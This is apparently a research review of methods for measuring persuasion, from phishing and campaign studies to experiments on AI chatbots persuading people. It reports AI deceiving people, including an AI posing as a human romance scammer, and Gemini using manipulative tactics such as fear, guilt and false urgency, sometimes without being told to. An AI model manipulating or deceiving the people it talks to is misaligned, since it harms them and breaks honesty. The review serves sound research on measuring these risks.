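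In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, while a comparison group with similar knowledge of phishing rated other phishing emails 3.77. Participants found AI-written emails less suspicious when they seemed more personal or came from a more credible sender. These ratings may help predict which emails will work, but they aren't per-contact rates. People pay more attention to an email when examining it for a study than when clearing an inbox, and they can find it realistic without wanting to click on it.

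### A week of conversation with an AI scammer

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds an online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim toward a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which participants talked for seven days with either a human operator or an AI system posing as a person. The AI persuaded 46% to carry out a requested task, compared with 18% for the human operators. Participants also rated the AI significantly higher on emotional trust.

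This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can raise susceptibility above the level human scammers achieve. But the experiment measured whether people complied with a task, and they may be much less willing to send their savings. The result also depends on how skilled the human operators were compared with professional scammers.

Contact here means a week of conversation, so the 46% applies to people who talk for that long. In real scams, most people probably ignore the first message. If 2% of recipients talked for a week, the AI would succeed with 0.92% of everyone messaged and human operators with 0.36%.

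AI might also change how many people such scams reach. The scams now depend on workers in scam compounds, many of them trafficked or coerced, who each manage dozens of conversations at once. If AI let a gang hold ten times as many conversations, with the same success rates as in the experiment, successes would rise about 26-fold. A factor of 2.6 would come from greater success per conversation, which is all the experiment measured, and a factor of 10 from greater exposure.

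### Do volunteers behave like ordinary recipients?

People who agree to take part in a study may be unusually careful. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their older volunteers were, since they knew the study was about emails and received several test messages within a few days. If so, the 11% figure is too low.

The university recruits may have been less careful than usual. They had told the researchers their field and agreed to receive emails based on it, so they expected a message about a research project in that field. Signing up had raised what the Phish Scale calls premise alignment. But click rates can also be high among people who have not signed up for a study. About half of the NIST employees who received the fake safety notice from their director clicked on the link.

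Research on age offers some evidence that people's knowledge that they are being tested can change the result. The covert experiments found older people more vulnerable, but laboratory studies, in which participants know researchers are observing them, gave mixed results. In one, older people were worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones when they rated how suspicious each looked. In another, which asked participants to label emails as legitimate or phishing, older people detected more of the phishing emails. In a third, younger adults were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites. The tasks also differed, so awareness of the study may not fully explain the difference in results.

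Tests without individual consent have their own distortions. Employees at Lain's company had not agreed to the experiment, but they knew their employer occasionally sent fake phishing emails. Knowing this could have made them more suspicious, or less suspicious if it made them feel protected. When the researchers later surveyed some of the participants, 43% of those who remembered the training page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails.

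The Chicago test falls between these cases. Its participants had volunteered for research on aging but had not consented to the fake scam, so they had no particular reason to expect one. Their rate of 16.4% is higher than the 11% in California, but the Chicago participants were very old and dealt with a live caller, so the difference can't be attributed to consent. To measure the effect of consent, researchers would have to send the same message to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them about the study beforehand.

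## Media and campaign studies: assigned audiences and self-chosen ones

By the 1950s, psychologists who presented persuasive messages in experiments often found large changes in attitude, while researchers who surveyed real audiences found little change. Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, attributed the difference largely to who is exposed to a message and how. People in an experiment hear the message whether or not they would have chosen to. In ordinary life, people tend to choose media they already agree with, which leaves few people to convert.

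The best-known surveys followed American voters through presidential campaigns in the 1940s. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, report that after months of campaigning most respondents were more convinced of the views they had started with. Very few switched parties, and those who had seen more of the campaign were, if anything, less likely to switch. For decades, most political scientists believed that mass communication had "minimal effects". But the surveys would have given the same result if campaign messages were powerful but reached mainly people who had already decided. Unlike the experiments, which measured susceptibility under forced exposure, the surveys measured the combined result of susceptibility and chosen exposure.

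### Receiving a message and yielding to it

In the 1960s the psychologist McGuire split persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive the message, which for McGuire meant paying attention to it and understanding it, and then has to yield to it:

P(persuaded) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception).

Some traits raise one of these probabilities and lower the other. Educated people are more likely to follow a complicated argument, but they also know more facts that count against it. The figures below are invented.

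| Education | Receive the message | Yield once they receive it | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 8% |

A survey of the public would find the middle group most affected. An experiment that made sure everyone heard and understood the message would find the least educated group easiest to persuade. Both results would be correct, but only the experiment would show the risk if the sender simplified the message. If a short video raised reception in the least educated group to 60%, it would persuade 30% of them, three times as many as before.

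People can ignore or misunderstand a message that reaches them, so even a per-contact rate of persuasion depends on attention and understanding as well as willingness to yield.

The political scientist Zaller extended McGuire's idea in 1992 with a "receive-accept-sample" model. Researchers have since applied its first two steps to AI persuasion. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are better at rejecting those that conflict with their values. Zaller expected moderately aware people to be the easiest to persuade, because they notice political messages but can't argue back effectively, according to a summary in *Persuading the enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019). In the "sample" step, people answer survey questions using whatever considerations come to mind, and a message they have just heard comes to mind easily. A questionnaire given straight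 after a message may therefore record a larger change than would remain on election day.

### Being assigned a message and being reached by it

In a field experiment, researchers can decide whom a campaign tries to contact but not whom it reaches. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment by Gerber and Green, who randomly assigned get-out-the-vote messages among 29,380 voters before a 1998 election in New Haven, Connecticut. Turnout was 44.8% without canvassing and 47.2% in the group assigned to it, although canvassers reached only 27% of the households on their list.

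The difference of 2.4 percentage points is the effect of being *assigned* a visit, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It tells a campaign what to expect from sending canvassers out again. The effect on the people they actually *reached* has to be larger. If canvassing changes nothing for people who never meet a canvasser, the whole 2.4 points must come from the 27% who did. So

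effect of assignment = share reached × effect on those reached,

and the effect on those reached is 2.4 ÷ 0.27, or 8.9 points.

Comparing the people canvassers reached with those they missed can overstate the effect of a visit, because people who are at home and open the door may be likelier to vote anyway. Suppose 55% of the people reached would have voted without a visit. Turnout without canvassing was 44.8% overall, so 41% of the people missed would have voted. The visits added 8.9 points among the people reached, which would bring their turnout to about 64%. Comparing that with the 41% among those missed would give an effect of 23 points.

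Dividing by the share reached assumes that assignment affects turnout only through contact. If canvassers left a leaflet at every house where nobody answered, and this raised turnout there by half a point, the leaflets would account for 0.37 of the 2.4 points, and the effect of a conversation would be 7.5 points instead of 8.9. The calculation also assumes that canvassers reached nobody in the comparison group. Even if both assumptions hold, the 8.9 points apply to people who open the door to canvassers, and the rest of the town might respond differently.

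### The persuasion rate

Some of the people whom canvassers reached were going to vote anyway, so nobody could persuade them to. The *persuasion rate* leaves such people out of the denominator. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behavior among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate it as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y_0).

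- y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks.
- e_T and e_C are the shares of the two groups whom the message reaches.
- y_0 is the share who would do it if there were no message. Researchers usually substitute y_C, which is close enough if the message reaches few people in the control group or has little effect.

The New Haven canvassers had a persuasion rate of 100 × 0.024/0.27 × 1/0.552, or 16.1%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report 15.6%, presumably because they used less rounded figures. Mailed cards with the same content had a persuasion rate of 1.0%.

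A message can have a high persuasion rate even if it changes overall behavior only slightly. In one hypothetical case, a mailer raises turnout by one percentage point, but it reaches only 10% of the treatment group, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. Its persuasion rate is 50%, because half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted did so.

DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Political Impact of Media Bias* uses the same measure to compare surveys, laboratory experiments and field experiments. In the following table, "outcome" means the share who voted, or said they would vote, for the favored party. In the survey, it means the share who wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq.

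| Study | Outcome in comparison group | Outcome in exposed or assigned group | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: one 30-second political advertisement | 53.0% | 56.8% | 100% | 8% |
| Field: free subscription to the *Washington Post* | 29.1% | 36.3% | 94% | 11% |
| Survey: viewers of Fox News against the whole sample | 22% | 33% | 100% | 14% |

For example, the rate in the newspaper row is 100 × 0.072/0.94 × 1/0.709, or about 11%. The survey has the highest rate but is the weakest evidence of persuasion, because people who already believed in the weapons may have preferred Fox News. In the other two studies, researchers decided who received the material.

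These rates also measure the effects of very different kinds of exposure. The laboratory participants saw one advertisement and immediately stated their voting intentions, whereas the subscribers received a newspaper for weeks before reporting how they had voted. Some subscribers may not have read the *Post*. If only half of the households that received it did, the persuasion rate among readers would be about 22%.

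Uncertainty about exposure can make estimates of persuasion very imprecise. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, studied towns where cable companies added Fox News, a conservative channel, in the four years before the 2000 presidential election. They estimated that the channel's arrival raised the Republican vote share there by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, and that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 3% to 8% for the same gain in votes. Better election data would do little to narrow the range, because the uncertainty is mostly about who watched the channel and how much.

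Exposure and the message can also change together. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that the effect of Fox News on presidential elections grew between 2000 and 2008 because more people watched it and because its slant became more conservative.

### People who move the wrong way

The formula gives the true persuasion rate only if no one reacts against the message. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call this the assumption of no backlash. It lets them divide the people a message reaches into three types: those it persuades, those who already agreed and those it can't persuade.

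Suppose a misleading broadcast reaches 100 people, 60 of whom already hold the false belief it promotes. If 10 of the other 40 come to believe it, the average effect is 10 percentage points. Dividing that by the 40% who could be persuaded gives a persuasion rate of 25%. Now suppose the broadcast convinces 12 people but leads two of the original believers to drop the belief. The average effect is still 10 points and the formula still gives 25%, although the broadcast persuaded 12 of the 40, or 30%. With backlash, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on the persuasion rate.

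Jun and Lee also define a reverse rate, which is, among people who did what the message asked, the share who would not have done so without it. In the case without backlash, 70 people end up with the false belief and 10 of them hold it because of the broadcast, so the reverse rate is 14%. Courts often ask this kind of question because they start from a harm that has already happened and want to know whether the defendant caused it.

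The newspaper experiment shows that a message can move people in an unexpected direction. The researchers also gave some households the *Washington Times*, a right-leaning paper, and those households voted more Democratic too, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that both papers had informed readers about recent Republican scandals. If so, the effect came from the news rather than from either paper's slant.

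*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual formula does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual group of people. In the canvassing example, the 8.9 points are an effect on people who open the door, but the denominator, 0.552, is the share of *everyone* in the comparison group who didn't vote. If 55% of those who open the door would have voted anyway, their true persuasion rate is 8.9 ÷ 45, or about 20%. If only 35% would have, it is 8.9 ÷ 65, or about 14%, and the formula's 16% is too high. According to the paper, the formula often overestimates the rate.

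Jun and Lee's 2024 paper extends the persuasion rate to cases without randomization by comparing changes over time. Suppose support for a party rises from 40% to 52% among readers of a newspaper that endorses it, and from 42% to 46% among other people. If the readers would otherwise have moved by the same 4 points, their support would have reached 44%, so the endorsement added 8 points. Dividing those 8 points by the 56% of readers who would not otherwise have supported the party gives a persuasion rate of about 14%. This works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the endorsement, which is doubtful when people choose a newspaper because their views are already shifting.

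Some people may be easy to persuade even where the average effect is close to zero. Kalla and Broockman's review of 49 field experiments reported minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in general elections. But their *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017) describes how Working America, a canvassing organization, ran early experiments to find which voters responded and then sent its canvassers to them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. Like the fraudsters who bought lists of past victims, the organization raised its success rate by changing whom it contacted.

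### Letting some participants choose

A forced-exposure experiment measures the average effect on everyone, including people who would never seek out the message. To measure the effect on people who would seek it out, researchers can assign some participants to an option and let others choose. With only two options, three averages are enough to estimate this effect. For example, an invented experiment might use a political video and a cooking video, and measure support for a policy.

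| Group | Watch the political video | Support the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the cooking video | 0% | 40.0% |
| Assigned the political video | 100% | 46.0% |
| Free to choose | 25% | 40.5% |

Random assignment made the groups alike, so a quarter of the people assigned the cooking video would have chosen the political one. The free-choice group differs from the cooking group only because that quarter watched the political video, so the effect on people who choose it is 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2 points. The group assigned the political video differs from the free-choice group only because the other three-quarters watched it too, so the effect on them is (46 − 40.5) ÷ 0.75, or 7.3 points.

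The forced-exposure experiment would show an effect of 6 points, while a survey of people free to choose would show a change of half a point. As in Hovland's puzzle, the results would differ even though neither study was wrong. The method depends on the assumption that being allowed to choose doesn't itself change how people respond. It also needs many participants, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the margin of error by four.

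With three options, the averages are no longer enough, so De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues first asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, the left-leaning channel MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated tasks, half the participants received one of the three articles at random, while the other half picked one. The Fox article opposed legalizing marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it, and the Food Network article was about subjects such as saving money on groceries. Everyone then answered ten questions on drug policy, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

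Among participants who could choose, those who picked Fox were 0.16 more conservative than those who picked MSNBC. Most of this gap reflects who chose each article. The assigned half showed how much a single article could add:

| Stated preference | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
|---|---|
| Food Network | 0.04 |
| Fox News | 0.035 |
| MSNBC | 0.018 (not statistically significant) |

From these effects, the researchers estimated that making each side read the other's article would narrow the gap from 0.16 to about 0.10.

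Partisan articles shifted the views of people who preferred to read about food at least as much as anyone else's, yet these people are the least likely to see such articles in ordinary life. Only 30% of participants who could choose picked the Food Network, but that share depended on the options offered. When a trial run offered several kinds of entertainment, so many people chose entertainment that the full study would have become too expensive. Exposure to partisan news and susceptibility to it may therefore be negatively correlated, in which case the average effect under forced exposure would overstate the total effect on the public.

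The evidence for these group differences is weaker than the evidence that the articles persuaded people on average. Between 16% and 19% of participants who were free to choose did not pick what they had said they preferred. When the researchers assumed nothing about how these participants would respond, none of the effects by group was statistically significant. Even with mild assumptions, the effect on people who preferred the Food Network could be zero if the opinions of those who said they preferred it and those who chose it differed by 0.02 on the scale.

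Participants who preferred MSNBC were less willing to share or discuss the article they had read if it came from Fox, which could reduce how many other people saw it. An article that persuades readers without making them want to share it will spread less than one that does both, and measuring only attitudes would not capture this difference.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated both factors for 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that were popular on Facebook in the United States between January and March 2021. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline affected their intention to get vaccinated (MIT Sloan, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*, 2024). The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine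 was harmful to health. They used this finding, along with ratings from other participants and a language-processing model, to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links, then multiplied each link's predicted effect by its number of views.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the main results, which are averages over about 233 million American users:

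| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation | Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million (0.3% of all 2.7 billion) | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Total effect on vaccination intentions, per user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged links did about 46 times as much total damage as the flagged ones, although each view did less. One *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The story was true and reported that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. Testing headlines alone was reasonable because more than 90% of people browsing social media read no further, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact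 of misleading headlines from mainstream news*.

Multiplying views by effects requires several assumptions:

- A headline in a news feed has the same effect as one that a survey asks people to read.
- The Facebook users who see a link respond like the survey participants.
- Each further view adds as much as the one before.
- The model's predictions hold for thousands of headlines that nobody tested.

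These assumptions affect the totals more than the comparison between the two kinds of link. If people scrolling through Facebook notice only a tenth of the headlines, both totals fall by nine-tenths and the ratio remains 46. If each additional view has less effect than the last, the ratio falls, because people saw far more of the unflagged links. But only an extreme error would reverse the conclusion. The flagged links averaged 0.037 views per user, so their total effect of 0.05 points implies about 1.3 points per view. To match the total for unflagged links, each view of a flagged link would have had to lower vaccination intentions by about 60 points.

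The absolute figures are much less certain. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen estimated that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged content, but called this a "back-of-the-envelope" figure. It also assumes that changes in stated intentions lead to changes in behavior.

Other experiments cast doubt on the effect per view. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports two experiments in which false headlines about COVID-19 vaccines did not reduce people's intention to get vaccinated, and another in which accurate information about the vaccines made no difference. One possible reason is that most participants had already made up their minds. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health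 Misinformation*, concludes from a wider set of experiments that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. A small effect can still matter when a headline gets 50 million views, but small effects are hard to measure precisely, and any error in the estimate per view is also multiplied by 50 million.

### Counting the people who believe what they see

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, made a similar calculation for Twitter but allowed both exposure and belief to vary with political ideology. They followed 139 of the most popular news articles from late 2019 and early 2020, of which fact-checkers rated 37 false or misleading. For each article they estimated

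r = Σ x_i p_i,

where x_i is the number of exposed users in ideological group i, p_i is the share of survey respondents in that group who thought the article true, and r is the number of "receptive" users, who both saw the article and would probably believe it. About 90 people evaluated each article within 48 hours of its publication, so their answers reflected what the public knew at the time.

Estimating receptive users separately for each group accounts for some of the correlation between exposure and susceptibility. If 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives would believe an article that reaches 160 liberals and 40 conservatives, the formula gives 64 + 4 = 68 receptive users. Applying the simple average of the two rates, 25%, to all 200 users would give only 50.

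| | 37 false or misleading articles | 102 true articles |
|---|---|---|
| Potential exposures | 16.5 million | 492 million |
| Exposures of receptive users | 5.8 million | 375 million |
| Share receptive | 35% | 76% |

Most users exposed to the false articles were not politically extreme, but those likely to believe them tended to be. Counting views would therefore have given a misleading picture of who was likely to believe the articles.

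The exposure figures are upper bounds, because Tokita and colleagues assumed that everyone who followed an account saw the articles it posted. They also assumed that belief depended only on ideology. People who follow accounts that post false stories may be more trusting of such stories than survey respondents with the same politics, in which case 35% is too low. The surveys also measured belief without a baseline, so someone who already believed a claim counts as receptive even if the article changed nothing. Allen, Watts and Rand avoided this problem by measuring the change that each headline caused.

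These two studies changed what researchers count as harm from misinformation. Earlier work mostly measured it by shares or views, and an influential line of research held that false news spreads faster than true news on Twitter. Tokita and colleagues found that true articles reached a far larger number of receptive people in the first hours, both because more users saw them and because a larger share believed them. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), published the same year, lists three common misperceptions, including the idea that average exposure to problematic content is high. Low average exposure doesn't rule out serious harm to the few people who see a great deal of such content. The Facebook study also shows that content can mislead without being false.

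Tokita and colleagues also simulated ways a platform could respond to the false articles. Warning labels, which they assumed would make users 25% less likely to share an article and 17% less likely to believe it, cut the number of exposed receptive users by at most 22% on average. Making the posts 75% less likely to appear in people's feeds cut it by up to 68%. An average false article reached 61% of its receptive audience within six hours, so if fact-checking took more than ten hours, even the strongest measure prevented a quarter or less of the exposure.

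## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly rely on forced exposure, as Hovland's laboratory psychologists did. They pay people to talk to a chatbot, then compare their views with those of a control group. The difference is the chatbot's *efficacy*, meaning how much contact with it changes people's beliefs or actions. Everyone in the chatbot group has a conversation, so efficacy doesn't measure how many people would have one in ordinary life.

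### What a shift of nine points means

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. The models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the most advanced. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one of 707 stances, then rated the statements again. The AI conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

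This figure is an average shift on a scale, not a share of people. It would be the same if everyone had moved 9.4 points, or if 94 people in every 1,000 had moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else had moved. It is therefore not a per-contact rate like the click rates in phishing tests, and can't be converted into a number of people persuaded without data on how individuals moved.

The 9.4-point average also combines very different kinds of contact. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from large amounts of text, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points. Giving the model information about the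 participant added only 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an operator who combined the most persuasive options could move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. A risk estimate therefore depends on which of these setups an operator would choose.

Fact-checking software rated 30% of claims inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

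Participants had to stay for two exchanges to receive their fee, and could then leave. On average they stayed for seven, over nine minutes, so most of the average conversation was voluntary. This is mild evidence that people find such conversations engaging, though the participants had already signed up for a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement outside surveys a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion.

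### AI against debaters and canvassers

The size of an AI's persuasive effect is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with expert humans in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The models included several versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic, to control for the effect of simply having a conversation.

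In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued about ten British policy issues. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, were paid to research them in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift against the neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
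| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

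Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, give or take about 1.6 points. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, more claims went with more persuasion, so the AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could deliver. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it can't show which mattered more. The result also suggests that the AI's lead would be smaller where people expect short messages.

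In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per participant and the AI by 21 pence. The money was real, but £1 is a small sum to someone who has just received it as a bonus.

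Most of the change in attitudes did not last. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on a new donation decision had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect had remained after a month. A risk estimate based on answers given straight after a conversation would therefore overstate the AI's effect five to ten months later about sevenfold, although a short-lived change could still matter if it came just before a vote or a payment.

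### AI against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) examined whether a chatbot persuades people more than a political advertisement does. Voters are much more likely to see such an advertisement than to meet a champion debater. The researchers tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage in the United States and lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. People in the baseline group watched an unrelated video or, because of a technical fault, saw a blank page.

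Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who took the promoted side afterwards, so their percentage points refer to people. On immigration, chatbots raised that share by 20.3 points and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5, so the chatbots won over about seven more people in every 100. In a 2025 study with an older model, Chen, Kalla, Le and others had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

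The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker. The fault that produced the blank page had affected the minimum-wage video, so Chen and colleagues borrowed an estimate of the video's effect from the 2025 study. That estimate was 9.7 points, and it fell to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, at 13.6 points, but about half of their lead over the adjusted estimate depends on the adjustment.

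The median conversation had seven exchanges, in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. Unsurprisingly, this persuaded more people than a video of a minute or less. The experiment did not test whether the chatbot would still persuade more people if participants spent equal time on each. Forced exposure also removes an important advantage of advertisements, which can reach people who are doing something else, while a chatbot needs someone to write back.

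The second experiment had no advertisement group but used newer models, each of which argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. Every model was better at increasing support for the policies than at reducing it. This could mean that the models argue better for liberal positions, or that opponents of these policies were easier to persuade than supporters. Because the two groups were different people, the result does not separate the models' persuasive skill from the participants' susceptibility.

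The instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked well in 2025, gave mixed results here. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A test with only one prompt could therefore rank either model first, depending on the prompt, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

### Do changes of attitude predict actions?

People can agree with a chatbot without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both agreement and action, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects including electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant submitted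 a name and email address on a separate page. The comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also gave slightly more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition.

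The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Both correlations are very imprecise because they rest on so few conditions. With only eight conditions, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8.

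The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not previously supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. A test of attitudes alone would therefore miss much of an AI system's ability to turn existing sympathy into action. Researchers also could not assume from a study's effect on attitudes that actions would change in proportion.

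### Google DeepMind's test of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the AI used manipulative tactics, which none of the four projects above did. Their Google DeepMind study, whose definitions of persuasion and manipulation appear at the start, used Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

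The company has a practical use for such tests. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, likewise presented the study as research on how people might misuse AI. Misuse depends on what a model can achieve when someone tells it to manipulate. A separate concern is whether a model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. The study therefore had three groups of roughly equal size:

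- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- The baseline group read the slanted information cards.

In the policy experiments, the hidden goal was to build support for or opposition to a national policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake part of their bonus on the result. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants learned this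 only afterwards.

#### Propensity and efficacy

*Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues tracked eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming outsiders. In the policy experiments, they used another language model to check each of Gemini's responses for these tactics. In all nine experiments, they measured *efficacy* by the share of participants who changed their views or took an action. The table shows propensity and efficacy for public policy.

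| Public policy experiments | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with at least one manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Changed sides, among people who began opposed to the promoted view | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Strengthened their view, among those who began neutral or in agreement | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
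| Donated to the promoted side | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |

The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but it changed hardly any more minds. None of the differences in outcome between the two AI groups was statistically significant. However, the margin of error is wide, at about 6 percentage points for the share of people who changed sides, so the extra tactics could have raised that share by as many as 9 points or slightly reduced it.

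Across all three subjects, nine of the 12 comparisons between the two AI groups showed no significant difference. In health, though, 55% of participants changed sides when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only the hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues validated their automated checker only on policy conversations, so they did not measure propensity in health. It is therefore unclear whether manipulative tactics produced that gap or the longer instructions made the model more persuasive in some other way.

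Some tactics may also backfire. Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt in response to participants who were already resisting.

Neither measure gives the rate of *successful manipulation*. Someone may have changed sides because of a sound argument in the same conversation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". To isolate the effect of a tactic, researchers would have to assign it at random while keeping the rest of the conversation as similar as possible.

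#### What the propensity figures count

The 30.3% (when the model was instructed to manipulate) and 8.8% (when it had only a hidden goal) are shares of responses, not of conversations, so the 8.8% does not mean that 8.8% of users encountered manipulation. Every participant had at least five exchanges. If each response had the same independent chance of containing a tactic, 84% of five-exchange conversations would include at least one in the instructed condition, and 37% in the hidden-goal condition. If the tactics were concentrated in some conversations, these shares of conversations would be lower.

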